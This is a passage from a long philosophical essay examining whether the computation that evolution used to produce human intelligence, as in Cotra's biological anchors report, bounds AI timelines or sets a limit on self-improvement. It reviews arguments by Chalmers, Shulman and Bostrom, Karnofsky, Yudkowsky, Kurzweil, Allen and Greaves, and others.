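In *The Singularity*, a philosophical paper on whether AI will lead to ever more intelligent machines, Chalmers (2010) states the evolutionary argument in two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI within centuries, unless a disaster or a decision not to build it prevents them. He supports the second premise by arguing that evolution had no intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to do the job much faster.

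Chalmers accepts that a critic could say evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to duplicate. He therefore adds to both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so anyone who thinks it took extraordinary luck must reject the first premise. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half. But he also wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that the pioneers of each method had made optimistic predictions that were followed by disappointment. Evolution's success does not improve that record, which is evidence about engineers.

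The argument leaves open how people would produce AI. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish a version in which engineers find their own method from one in which computers repeat evolution's method.

| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Evolution produced human intelligence. | The same |
| Premise 2 | If so, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce. | The same |
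| Premise 3 | If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat evolution's search on a human timescale. |
| Premise 4 | If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long. | None |
| Conclusion | Engineers will produce human-level AI before long. | Genetic algorithms will before long produce human-level AI. |

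"Non-hard" means roughly that evolution would produce human-level intelligence on most planets with life. Earth's history alone may not establish this, because any species that asks the question must live on a planet where evolution produced that intelligence, however rare such planets are.

If the second premise holds, the argument from problem difficulty depends on the third, which infers what engineers can do from what evolution can do. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this inference requires some optimism about human problem-solving or about AI researchers, and that the evidence for such optimism has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. But someone who trusts AI researchers to find enough clever tricks will expect them to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind search, and doesn't need evolution's example. The argument is therefore useful mainly to people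 with moderate confidence in engineers.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires much less ingenuity but far more computation. Its third premise is that we will have enough computation to run the search, and evolution's success does not support that claim. Shulman and Bostrom did not expect even a century of Moore's law to make a straightforward rerun of evolution possible, so they thought the premise could be true only if a cleverer search used far less computation than evolution did, perhaps as much as thirty orders of magnitude less.

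### What an engineer could save

Shulman and Bostrom list several ways natural selection is inefficient at producing intelligence, and think an engineer could avoid them fairly easily.

- **Unrelated traits.** Much of natural selection acts on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. A programmer can score candidates on intelligence alone.
- **Short lives.** In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before its ability to learn has paid off, which weakens selection for learning. A programmer can keep the candidates alive.
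- **Lethal mutations and statistical regularities.** Unlike natural selection, a program can record which changes have failed and use the results of one change to judge similar ones.
- **Local optima.** A person who notices that the search is stuck can make it explore more widely, or give the candidates a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests.

Some of these would save little or no computation. Avoiding lethal mutations would prevent many failed births but save hardly any of Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, because that total counts only computation by neurons, and an embryo that dies before it has a nervous system adds nothing to it. Longer lives would increase the computation needed for each test. Large savings would probably have to come from selecting directly for intelligence and from using tests much shorter than a lifetime.

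Shulman and Bostrom found it difficult to estimate the total saving even roughly, and wrote that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Starting from 10^41 FLOP, a saving of 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10^36, as much as a trillion human brains would perform in thirty years at 10^15 FLOP/s each. A saving of 10 leaves 10^31, or ten million brains for the same period. A saving of 25 would leave 10^16 FLOP, or ten seconds of one brain, which is too little to find and test a human-level mind. The largest figure makes sense only if the starting point is much higher, like the 4 × 10^51 FLOP at the top of their range.

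Cutting this waste might make the search feasible, but nobody has shown that the search would still work. Evolution shows only that the wasteful version works, and some of the apparent waste may have been useful. For example, contests with parasites may have helped keep populations varied, which makes them less likely to get stuck. Designing a smooth series of tests, like designing a purpose-built environment, also requires some understanding.

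### Evolution's computation as an upper limit

Cotra's evolution anchor is the hypothesis that human-made architectures and training methods will be about as efficient as natural selection, as she describes it in a passage quoted in Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. It therefore doesn't estimate how much computation better methods would save. Anyone who expects engineers to do better can treat the 10^41 FLOP as an upper limit.

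Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her report, takes this view in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" because machine learning can make much faster progress than natural selection's trial and error. He argues that rerunning the whole history of natural selection should rediscover whatever is special about human brains, even if they reason in ways that no present method could match. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he notes that Cotra's projections make enough computation to do this affordable by 2100. This is one reason he gave transformative AI about a two-in-three chance of arriving by then.

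Cotra treated the limit as uncertain. A comment under *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes her as expecting some machine-learning researchers to argue that AI would need substantially more computation than all animal brains have performed. She disagreed, but thought that possibility should get substantial weight within the hypothesis. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she also assigned a 10% probability to all her anchors being too low. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said her model's estimates of the computation required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

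Sempere's objection that a rerun would also have to simulate the environment led to a dispute over how much the anchor's uncertainty matters. One commenter calculated that 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, less than half of what Cotra allows for the brains, would provide about 10^10 FLOP/s for each square metre of the Earth's surface. That is 10^12 FLOP/s for each ten-by-ten-metre square, which he reckoned was about the speed of a high-end graphics card. He conceded that giving each worm its own graphics card would take about seven orders of magnitude more, but saw little harm in raising the anchor by six orders of magnitude, since the people he knew used it only as a loose upper bound. Another participant replied that the anchor had been a particularly strong argument for taking the risks of AI this century seriously, even for people who were otherwise sceptical.

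Both have a point, because they have different uses in mind. Six orders of magnitude hardly change a forecast that gives the anchor a weight of 10%. But someone who expects AI by 2100 because evolution's computation will be affordable by then would have to wait another forty years, if affordable computation grows tenfold every 6.7 years, the rate Shulman and Bostrom quote. Karnofsky also acknowledges that computation may not be the only obstacle. Researchers would have to arrange for an AI system to attempt the important tasks a huge number of times, which could be prohibitively difficult however cheap computers become.

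Forecasts have since moved well inside the limit. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra's central date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, and that most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. An early arrival would be compatible with an upper limit but would not confirm that 10^41 FLOP of blind search would have been enough, because gradient training is a different kind of search.

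### An answer to the complexity brake

Allen and Greaves expected the complexity brake to hold back superhuman AI. Cannon replied that the singularity "does not require understanding", but he based his case on brain scanning and did not mention evolution. He expected the resolution of brain scans to keep improving exponentially, and he assumed that thought depends on the brain's pattern rather than its material. He cited progress in functional MRI in response to Allen's objection that a scan must capture how the brain functions as well as its structure.

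That answer is weak because functional MRI tracks blood flow through regions that each contain many thousands of neurons, which is too coarse to show what individual cells do. Even with the complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, biologists had not built a faithful simulation of the worm by 2020.

Evolution supports Cannon's conclusion better than scanning does, but only the argument from evolutionary algorithms avoids the complexity brake. The argument from problem difficulty assumes that engineers are good enough at solving such problems, which Allen and Greaves doubted, so it begs the question against them. To object to an evolutionary search, they would have to argue that it takes too much computation or that evolution was lucky.

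A singularity also requires AI systems to go well beyond human level. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He doubts that brain emulation is extendible, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent, though fast copies might speed up research. He thinks artificial evolution probably is extendible, since people could improve the algorithm and run it longer.

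Search has an advantage over scanning here, but Chalmers does not estimate how much computation the extra search would take. He expects AI to pass human level "soon after" reaching it, by which he means within decades. If each further gain in intelligence took as much blind search as natural selection needed to produce the human brain, AI systems could keep improving without any understanding, but do so very slowly.

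## The view that evolution's cost shows blind search is too wasteful

People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly can accept that evolution produced intelligence without understanding it, but still object that blind search is too wasteful. A method that needs 10^41 FLOP is of little use to anyone without that much computation. Progress would then have to come from understanding how intelligence works, which Allen and Greaves expected to be slow.

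### The case from the complexity brake

Allen and Greaves were replying to Kurzweil's forecast that the singularity would arrive around 2045, which he based on his Law of Accelerating Returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially. A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), reproduces long extracts from both sides. Allen and Greaves object that such laws only extrapolate past rates and can stop holding. Their main point is that faster hardware isn't enough, because running existing software faster doesn't make it smarter. Somebody has to write better software, and they thought this required an understanding of cognition that scientists had barely begun to acquire.

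To meet Kurzweil's date, brain science would have to speed up enormously, and they saw no sign of that. In the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe scientific progress as irregular, with unpredictable insights between long periods of slow laboratory work. Occasionally a new paradigm makes researchers reconsider what they thought was settled. According to AI Impacts, their examples include the discoveries of long-term potentiation (a lasting strengthening of synapses through use) and of the brain's ability to rewire itself.

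AI Impacts divides Allen and Greaves's argument into three routes to the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. They argued that AI research, the third route, was far from its goal, was not improving exponentially and faced the same complexity brake. A search like natural selection would belong to this third route. The complexity brake is no reason to rule out such a search, because the search needs no theory, but the amount of computation evolution used might be.

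Their evidence is also only qualitative. AI Impacts points out that we can't predict whether researchers will get there by a particular date just from knowing that progress is slow and there is far to go. We would need comparable measures of how much brain science and AI have achieved and how fast each is moving.

In *Kurzweil responds*, a reply to Allen, Kurzweil (2011) defended his law by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single particle, but the laws of thermodynamics precisely predict the behaviour of the whole gas, and he argued that unpredictable individual projects likewise add up to a smooth trend. The comparison is weak because averaging works for a gas thanks to its particles moving largely independently, while projects in brain science may all depend on the same missing theory. If they do, averaging over them doesn't make progress predictable.

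### The dilemma that evolution's cost adds

Put together with the complexity brake, evolution's cost gives a more general argument:

1. Anyone who wants to make a more intelligent system must either understand intelligence well enough to design it or search without that understanding.
2. Searching without understanding costs something like what evolution used, which is out of reach.
3. The complexity brake slows the growth of understanding.
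4. Improvement will therefore be slow either way, and rapid self-improvement will not happen soon.

No one seems to have published the argument in exactly this form, so it is best treated as a reconstruction. Allen and Greaves accept the third step. Shulman and Bostrom support the second step for a straightforward rerun of evolution, but not for a cleverer search. Kurzweil comes close to the second step, though he rejects the conclusion. In a letter to the magazine Commentary about a review of his book, he denied that successful AI works by trial and error, arguing that most useful problems have so many possible solutions that such approaches "are useless". He may have meant a search that keeps no partial successes, in which case his remark doesn't apply to natural selection.

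If Cotra's anchor of 10^41 FLOP is roughly right, we certainly can't perform as much computation as evolution did. A billion of the V100 chips that Carlsmith describes, running at full speed, would take about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Faster chips would shorten this, but even the largest AI training runs still use many orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's figure.

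Even so, a large total is not enough to support the second step. Evolution's total covers all the computation from the first neurons to humans, but a system already as intelligent as a person has to find only the next improvement. Finding it could take much less computation than evolution used, or much more.

The third step has a similar gap. Allen and Greaves describe how human scientists come to understand things, but a more intelligent AI system might do it faster. The brake prevents rapid self-improvement only if the difficulty of each advance rises faster than the ability of the systems working on it.

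Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, gives a numerical example of how this could happen. Suppose the work needed to design a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and a team builds an AI system twice as intelligent as the whole team. The system can do twice as much work as the team did, so it can design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, or about 40% more intelligent. That successor has only 1.4 times the capacity of its designer, so it can design a system only 19% more intelligent than itself. The gains keep shrinking, and no successor is ever more than twice as intelligent as the first system.

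The ceiling depends on the implicit assumptions that every generation has the same amount of time and starts its design work from nothing. If each system could instead build on its predecessors' work, intelligence in the same model would keep rising by roughly equal amounts in equal times, with no ceiling but also no explosion. Naam chose the square by analogy, and we can't judge that choice from the amount of computation evolution used. A figure such as 10^41 FLOP covers reaching only one level of intelligence, and we would need figures for at least two levels to see how fast the required computation rises.

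### Waste, difficulty and Baum's argument

Evolution may have used a lot of computation because its search was inefficient, or because producing human intelligence takes a lot by any method. To call the search wasteful, we would have to know how much computation a better method needs for the same task.

Evolution may have used so much computation because blind search is wasteful, in which case better methods could need far less. But if intelligence is simply hard to find, better methods may need a lot of computation too. Anyone who argues that AI will improve slowly because evolution needed so much computation is therefore assuming that the task is difficult, even though the usual complaint is that the method is wasteful.

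As Baum argues, evolution could not have relied on brute force, so its search must have exploited some structure in the problem. For example, a small change to a genome often produces an animal much like its parents, and a part that works in one body can be useful in another.

Evolution's example mainly supports the view that search without understanding can work. Evolution had no theory of intelligence, but it produced human intelligence with far fewer trials than brute force would have needed. The argument that blind search is hopeless because there are too many designs to try must therefore be wrong, since it would also imply that humans could not have evolved.

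However, Baum's point also weakens the case for treating evolution's computation as an upper limit. The structure came from chemistry, the way embryos develop and the world animals lived in. A programmer who encodes candidates differently may find that small changes usually ruin them. Blind search would then need far more than 10^41 FLOP, and evolution's success would not guarantee that the search would ever finish.

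### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that no practical method could learn human-like cognition from data. This goes further than the claim that blind search is too wasteful, because if they are right, guided search would be impractical too.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has examples of situations and of what people did in them. Her task is to find a program that behaves in a similar way. They make the task easier for her than it would be in reality:

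- Her data contain no errors, and she can draw as many fair samples as she likes, though each takes some time.
- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A suitable program certainly exists, and it fits within a fixed amount of memory, K.
- The program only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would, and she only has to find it with some modest probability.

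For instance, if in some situation people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000 possibilities, a random choice would be human-like 1% of the time. Her program has to beat that by a margin that does not shrink too quickly as situations get more complicated.

Van Rooij and colleagues measure a situation's complexity by n, the number of binary digits needed to describe it. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. When n is 100, n^3 is a million and 2^n is about 10^30. Doubling n to 200 multiplies n^3 by eight and 2^n by about 10^30. An intractable problem may be easy when n is small, but every general method for solving it eventually becomes hopelessly slow as n grows.

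The proof depends on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets sample strings, each labeled yes or no, and a promise that either some efficient program below a certain size gets every label right or no program of that size does appreciably better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable. Such results rest on the standard but unproven assumption that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution.

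Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, run it several times and test the best resulting program on new samples. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof addresses a different problem from learning human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia's examples are supposed to record human behaviour, but to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, her method has to work on any data that a computer can generate efficiently, including data unlike anything people do. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but it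 doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the things fast methods cannot learn.

Guerzhoy tests this by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of pictures. The proof applies unchanged and implies that learning to classify the pictures is intractable, although a neural network had learned to do it well by 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey. A problem can be intractable in general even when many cases of it are easy.

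One could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. People can follow algorithms, and no fast method can learn to predict the output of some algorithms, such as cryptographic functions. Guerzhoy answers that people have little working memory and usually carry out long calculations on paper. If the examples include those intermediate steps, learning may become much easier, but if they leave the steps out, the task may no longer be a natural one. For instance, it would not be surprising if a learner failed to predict messages encrypted with a secret key it had never seen.

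Guerzhoy also points out that every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs because they detect the same local patterns anywhere in an image. A method with the right bias might learn human behaviour even if blind search would be intractable. Nobody knows whether such a bias exists for general intelligence, and Guerzhoy says he has not proved that learning it is feasible.

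His objection seems right, and it means we can infer little from the theorem about how much computation AI requires. Evolution's success is not a counterexample to the theorem, because natural selection only had to produce organisms that left descendants, not reproduce a given set of behaviours from examples. But the theorem doesn't show how much computation evolution's task required either. It describes how the worst cases grow as n increases, so it gives no number of FLOP to compare with 10^41.

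Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further on different grounds, arguing in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human-level general AI is mathematically impossible because intelligence belongs to complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They also reject rising benchmark scores as evidence against their view, citing contaminated training data and badly built tests. If they are right, neither search nor understanding could produce human-level intelligence on a computer, however much computation was used. Evolution poses a problem for part of their argument, since it produced intelligence without modelling anything. They can reply that it produced living organisms, which shows nothing about what software can do.

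### The size of the genome

Kurzweil replies more specifically to the complexity brake by arguing that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, so it cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves suppose. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs. Each takes 2 bits to record because there are four possibilities, which gives 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 million bytes. Much of this is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimates in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that it can be compressed to between 30 and 100 million bytes.

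A finished brain has around 100 trillion connections. Listing them would take some 460 trillion bytes, at about 37 bits per connection to identify which of 10^11 neurons it leads to. In the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, Kurzweil argues that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every neural circuit, so the brain must repeat the same patterns many times. He concludes that Allen must be wrong to call every circuit unique, and mentions about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms in the cortex.

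Genes do not specify every connection in the brain, but circuits can be unique without separate instructions for each. A short program with some randomness can generate a million different trees. Kurzweil accepts that experience then changes each brain further, but adds that AI systems can learn too. The genome also needs a cell and a developing body to have any effect. According to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), Kurzweil and his critic, the biologist PZ Myers, agree that nobody could work out how the brain functions from the genome alone.

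The physicist David Deutsch proposes an even shorter description. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he argues that the information for general intelligence must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, because humans have the ability and apes do not. The discussion raises the objections that the mother's body might influence how the foetus's genes work and that culture may supply part of the ability. A list of the DNA differences would also be of practical use only to someone who could start from a chimpanzee.

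The more basic answer to Kurzweil is that a short description can take a great deal of computation to find. A modern encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, but there are about 10^77 possible keys. Trying them all at one FLOP each would take 10^36 times as much computation as Cotra's anchor. In the problem that van Rooij and colleagues study, Dr. Ingenia likewise knows that a program of limited length exists, and the whole difficulty is finding it. Their proof may not apply to human behaviour, but it illustrates that a program's length is a poor guide to how much computation is needed to find it.

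The genome can't be as hard to find as an encryption key, though, because evolution found it by keeping partial successes. Someone guessing a key can't do that, since a guess with all but one digit right fails like any other wrong guess. Kurzweil's argument gives some reason to think people could eventually understand the brain's design, but it gives almost no information about how much computation they would need to discover that design without understanding it.

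### Between blind search and full understanding

Kurzweil wants researchers to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, then use that knowledge to guide AI design. But he also observes that much of AI has progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. If so, the first step of the dilemma overlooks the possibility of making progress without that insight.

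That step leaves only two options, understanding intelligence well enough to design it or searching blindly. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* calls the usual contrast between insight and random trial and error a "false dichotomy", and says that intelligent behaviour requires the two to work together. The same may be true of the search for intelligence. Gradient training already computes which way to adjust a network that nobody fully understands, and a well-chosen inductive bias can rule out many bad candidates before any testing.

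For the 20-letter string in the first section, a blind search that keeps its successes needs about 216 attempts on average. The average falls to 60 if the search can detect which positions are still wrong, and to 40 if it also keeps a record of the letters already tried in each position. Someone who knows the whole answer needs 20 changes. The two intermediate searches therefore avoid most of the extra attempts without being given any correct letters in advance.

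In a search for intelligence, guidance would have to reduce the work by much more. A billion V100 chips would take 32 billion years without guidance, so finishing in one year would require reducing the work by a factor of 32 billion.

Roitblat (2025) argues that current generative AI models succeed because people have already done most of the work by choosing the architecture, supplying the data and turning each task into a well-structured problem. The machine then only has to perform a relatively simple computation, such as gradient descent. On this view, people's partial understanding makes guided search feasible, and a system trying to improve itself without people would lose that advantage.

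Roitblat's objection makes the dilemma harder to escape, but blind search and a complete theory of intelligence are still not the only options. A system could improve itself without such a theory if its guesses about which changes to test were good enough to avoid most of evolution's failures. Experiments would have to show whether language models can guess that well. The dilemma holds only if no partial guidance of this kind, from people or machines, can save enough computation to matter.

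## The view that the number says little about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that a total for one hardly constrains the other. He therefore disagrees both with optimists who treat evolution's computation as an upper limit for AI and with sceptics who treat it as proof that blind search is hopeless. The essay is an imaginary conversation in which he answers a series of forecasters, from Moravec in 1988 to Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, in 2020.

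### From Moravec's forecast to evolution's total

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec used what scientists knew about the retina to estimate that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. Yudkowsky says they reached it in 2008, but nobody had built human-level AI by then.

He argues that the arrival date depends on how much computation is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computation they need given what they know. Moravec could extrapolate the available computation from a graph, but he had no graph of the growth of knowledge and almost no information about how knowledge changes the computation required. More careful work on the retina could not have made up for those gaps.

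Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. One quoted Moravec's forecast that the necessary speed would be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 but in a $1,000 personal computer only by 2030. Another cited his prediction of "human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. Yudkowsky answered only that Moravec might have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998. The essay's subtitle calls such forecasts "The Trick That Never Works", but a forecast for 2028 has not yet failed. Yudkowsky's example is still partly fair, because Moravec had given 2010 as the date for truly smart machines in his 1978 essay. Yudkowsky's argument about the missing information doesn't depend on the example, since a forecast can come true by luck.

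Around 2006, by Yudkowsky's account, someone on the internet added up all the operations that brains had performed before modern humans appeared. The total was about 10^43, though Yudkowsky is unsure of the exact figure, and the person concluded that human-level AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky replies that this repeats the mistake of assuming that AI will need about as much of some resource as biology did. He considers that mistake more basic than Moravec's omission of the search itself, which the calculation seemed to correct.

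Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. A brain uses energy from food to pump ions in and out of cells, while a chip runs on electric current. He thinks brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing how much they use would seem equally silly if we knew how each used it.

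Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the debate, *Biological Anchors*, quotes Karnofsky's answer to the energy comparison. He would take seriously a forecast based on power use if AI systems improved steadily as they used more power, if they had begun to see and recognise speech as their power use approached the brain's, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation meets these conditions. This seems a good reply, because the energy comparison shows that some resources are poor guides but not that computation is one of them. However, Karnofsky's evidence is about AI systems that engineers designed and trained. It supports comparing the computation of a trained network with that of a brain much better than comparing a research programme with 600 million years of natural selection.

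### How much a better method can save

Yudkowsky says he could tell in 2006 that 10^43 was far too high, although he did not foresee that gradient descent would become the leading method. Rerunning evolution appeals to people because they can propose it without any idea of how to build a mind. Since people rarely lose knowledge, he expected them to find a method that needs less computation long before they had enough computing power for the rerun.

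Alexander makes the related point that computation and understanding can partly replace each other. With unlimited computation, someone with no understanding could rerun evolution, or play perfect Go by checking every possible game. On this view, much of what we call understanding consists of ways to do, with less computation, things that were already possible in principle.

For readers who insist on using biological figures, Yudkowsky suggests a scale with evolution's total computation at one end and a single brain's at the other. Researchers in 1960, given an unlimited computer, might have needed the full 10^43 operations. Gradient descent has since cut the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, he says, and later discoveries will cut it further. If the single-brain end is the 10^24 FLOP a brain performs in thirty years, the scale spans 19 orders of magnitude and gradient descent has covered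 about half of it.

Yudkowsky admits that this only gets a slightly better answer out of a bad method. The ten orders of magnitude are also a difference between two estimates, since nobody has produced human-level intelligence both ways and compared the computation used.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who assisted Cotra with her report, compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. The same comparison can't be made at the modern standard of play, because the old programs could not reach it with any amount of computation.

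Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested why. Each method improves with more computation up to some point, after which the improvement slows sharply. Much of the benefit of a new method is that it can use more computation before this happens. If the same is true of intelligence, there is no fixed ratio between the computation evolution used and the amount an engineer would need. The ratio would depend on the level of intelligence and on how close the older method was to its limit. Natural selection had not reached its limit before it produced humans, but we do not know how far beyond them it could go.

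Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on the 2012 paper, defended the use of biological figures in the same discussion. He pointed out that the computation available to AI researchers had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the amount of human work on AI had grown by only a few. He thought hardware explained more of the field's progress than research effort did, partly because researchers develop new methods once they have enough computation to try them. Vanessa Kosoy, who was sceptical, described what would follow if people always found a good method soon after they had enough computation to run it. Biology's total would then be an upper limit on the computation people needed to match biology, and they would need less if biology's method was a poor one. She added that this would hold only if evolution had not found a kind of method that people are unable to discover.

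### A soft upper limit

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky argued that Cotra's report gives a "soft" upper bound on AI timelines. He said it estimates when certain expensive ways of building AI would become affordable. It does not assume that anyone will use them, only that by then somebody will probably have used one or found a cheaper one. He called the bound soft because these methods might not work. In his earlier article on bounding AI timelines, Karnofsky said that he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful.

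He agreed that evolution's total of 10^43 would be a bad central estimate, but he did not see how it was irrelevant. He thought people should be able to use computation at least as intelligently as natural selection did, so they should not need more than it used.

Yudkowsky's essay had anticipated the suggestion of a soft upper bound, replying that it assumes the imagined system would work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would soon stop improving. He was objecting to Cotra's estimates for training neural networks, and the objection has aged badly, as Astral Codex Ten credits her report with being right about scaling. It also does not apply to the total computation evolution used, because natural selection did produce human intelligence.

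Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent then points out that he cannot easily call an estimate both meaningless and predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this. He says that we can learn very little from the method about when AI will arrive, and that he separately expects AI sooner than Cotra does. Adam Shimi, a commenter who defended the essay, thought Yudkowsky would accept that evolution sets an upper limit on how much searching people have to do. That limit would be hard to express in FLOP, because people and evolution search so differently.

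If Shimi is right, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree mainly about whether such a remote limit should change anyone's forecast. A participant in the discussion of Karnofsky's reply explained how it could affect a forecast. Suppose we know only that the computation needed for human-level AI lies somewhere between what is available now and the limit, and we consider every order of magnitude in between equally likely. Each order of magnitude then has a 5% chance of containing the required amount if the limit is 20 orders of magnitude away, but only a 2.5% chance if it is 40 away. A nearer limit therefore makes early success more likely, even if nobody ever performs as much computation as evolution did.

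An opponent objected that improving an algorithm often makes it ten times more efficient, but savings of twenty orders of magnitude come from switching to a different kind of algorithm, so the limit for the old kind has no bearing on the new one. This is a fair description of how large savings happen, but the calculation does not depend on the new method descending from the old. Its weakness is that it gives every order of magnitude an equal chance, which reflects our ignorance and is not supported by anything in evolution's history. A different probability distribution would give a different answer from the same limit.

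Alexander also thought evolution's total irrelevant "except as an extreme upper bound". He imagines a Victorian scientist forecasting when spaceships will arrive. The scientist notes that the Moon travels through space, extrapolates the growth of ocean liners, and predicts space travel in 2052, when ships will be as big as the Moon. His error is to track a quantity that is easy to measure when the real obstacle is that nobody has worked out how to build a rocket. Alexander admits fudging the numbers to reach 2052, the year by which Cotra gave transformative AI a 50% chance.

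The joke applies better to Moravec's forecast than to an upper limit. Evolution's computation was part of a process that did produce intelligence, whereas the Moon's size has nothing to do with why it moves through space. But an upper limit is only useful to a forecaster if people can reach that much computation in time. When Alexander put less favourable assumptions about economic growth, spending on AI and the price of computation into Cotra's model, the evolution anchor on its own suggested that AI would probably not arrive this century.

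### The space that evolution searched

In a review of Cotra's report, Jennifer Lin questions whether evolution's total is an upper limit at all. Natural selection searched among genomes, each of which could grow into an animal. An engineer who wants to do as well with the same amount of computation has to specify some other space of designs, one that contains a design that can reach human-level intelligence and that the engineer can search efficiently. Lin argues that nobody knows how to specify such a space.

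Each requirement is easy to meet without the other. The set of all computer programs up to some enormous length presumably contains a human-level mind, if software can produce one at all. But changing a random instruction usually breaks a program, so a blind search may find no partial successes to keep, as happens with the 20-letter strings when only the complete string earns a score. A family of simple neural networks may be easy to search but contain nothing intelligent enough.

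An engineer could try to guarantee both properties by copying evolution's space exactly, with simulated DNA, cells and embryos. That space contains human brains, and natural selection found them there. But the simulation would have to include chemistry, and following every atom takes at least 10^60 operations. The limit of 10^41 FLOP applies only if the engineer leaves the chemistry out, and then evolution's success no longer guarantees that the search will succeed.

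Lin points out that engineers who try to follow evolution's route may need more computation than evolution used, or may never succeed. Yudkowsky's objection has the opposite practical effect, because he thinks engineers will find a route that needs much less computation, so evolution's total is far too high. Kosoy's condition is close to Lin's worry, because it also fails if evolution had access to something that people can't find. Karnofsky could reasonably reply that researchers have decades to look for a good space and that his limit was always soft. But the limit then depends on confidence in researchers, as the argument from problem difficulty does.

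### What remains of the other two views

Critics who consider evolution's total computation uninformative about AI may have different objections. Sempere and Meandering Moose think the number is wrong because it omits the environment or everything in an organism except its neurons. They would presumably care about a corrected number. Yudkowsky does not dispute the arithmetic, but says that no refinement of the total would make it relevant to when AI arrives. Karnofsky and Alexander accept the number only as an upper bound, and Lin would accept it as one only if someone first specified a suitable space of designs.

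If Yudkowsky is right, neither optimists nor sceptics can use the number. Optimists cannot argue that AI is likely by 2100 because evolution's computation will be affordable by then, and the person who calculated 10^43 in 2006 was wrong to conclude that AI was far away. If we treat the number as a ceiling instead, optimists can use it, provided that they can defend the ceiling against Lin. Sceptics still cannot, because a task may need far less computation than its ceiling.

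The sceptic can reply that Yudkowsky's argument depends on the difference between what evolution did and what engineers do, which is smallest when engineers run a blind search. Evolution's total is therefore some guide to how much computation a blind search would need, though Lin's objection means the real figure could be far higher. A sceptic who claims only that blind search is impractical can still cite that total, but that claim alone does not establish the dilemma in the previous section.

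None of these arguments affects the simpler point that evolution produced intelligence without anyone designing it. Yudkowsky himself argues similarly that AI must be possible because human brains already solve the problem, but he doesn't use this to predict when AI will arrive.

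## Which stretch of evolutionary history counts

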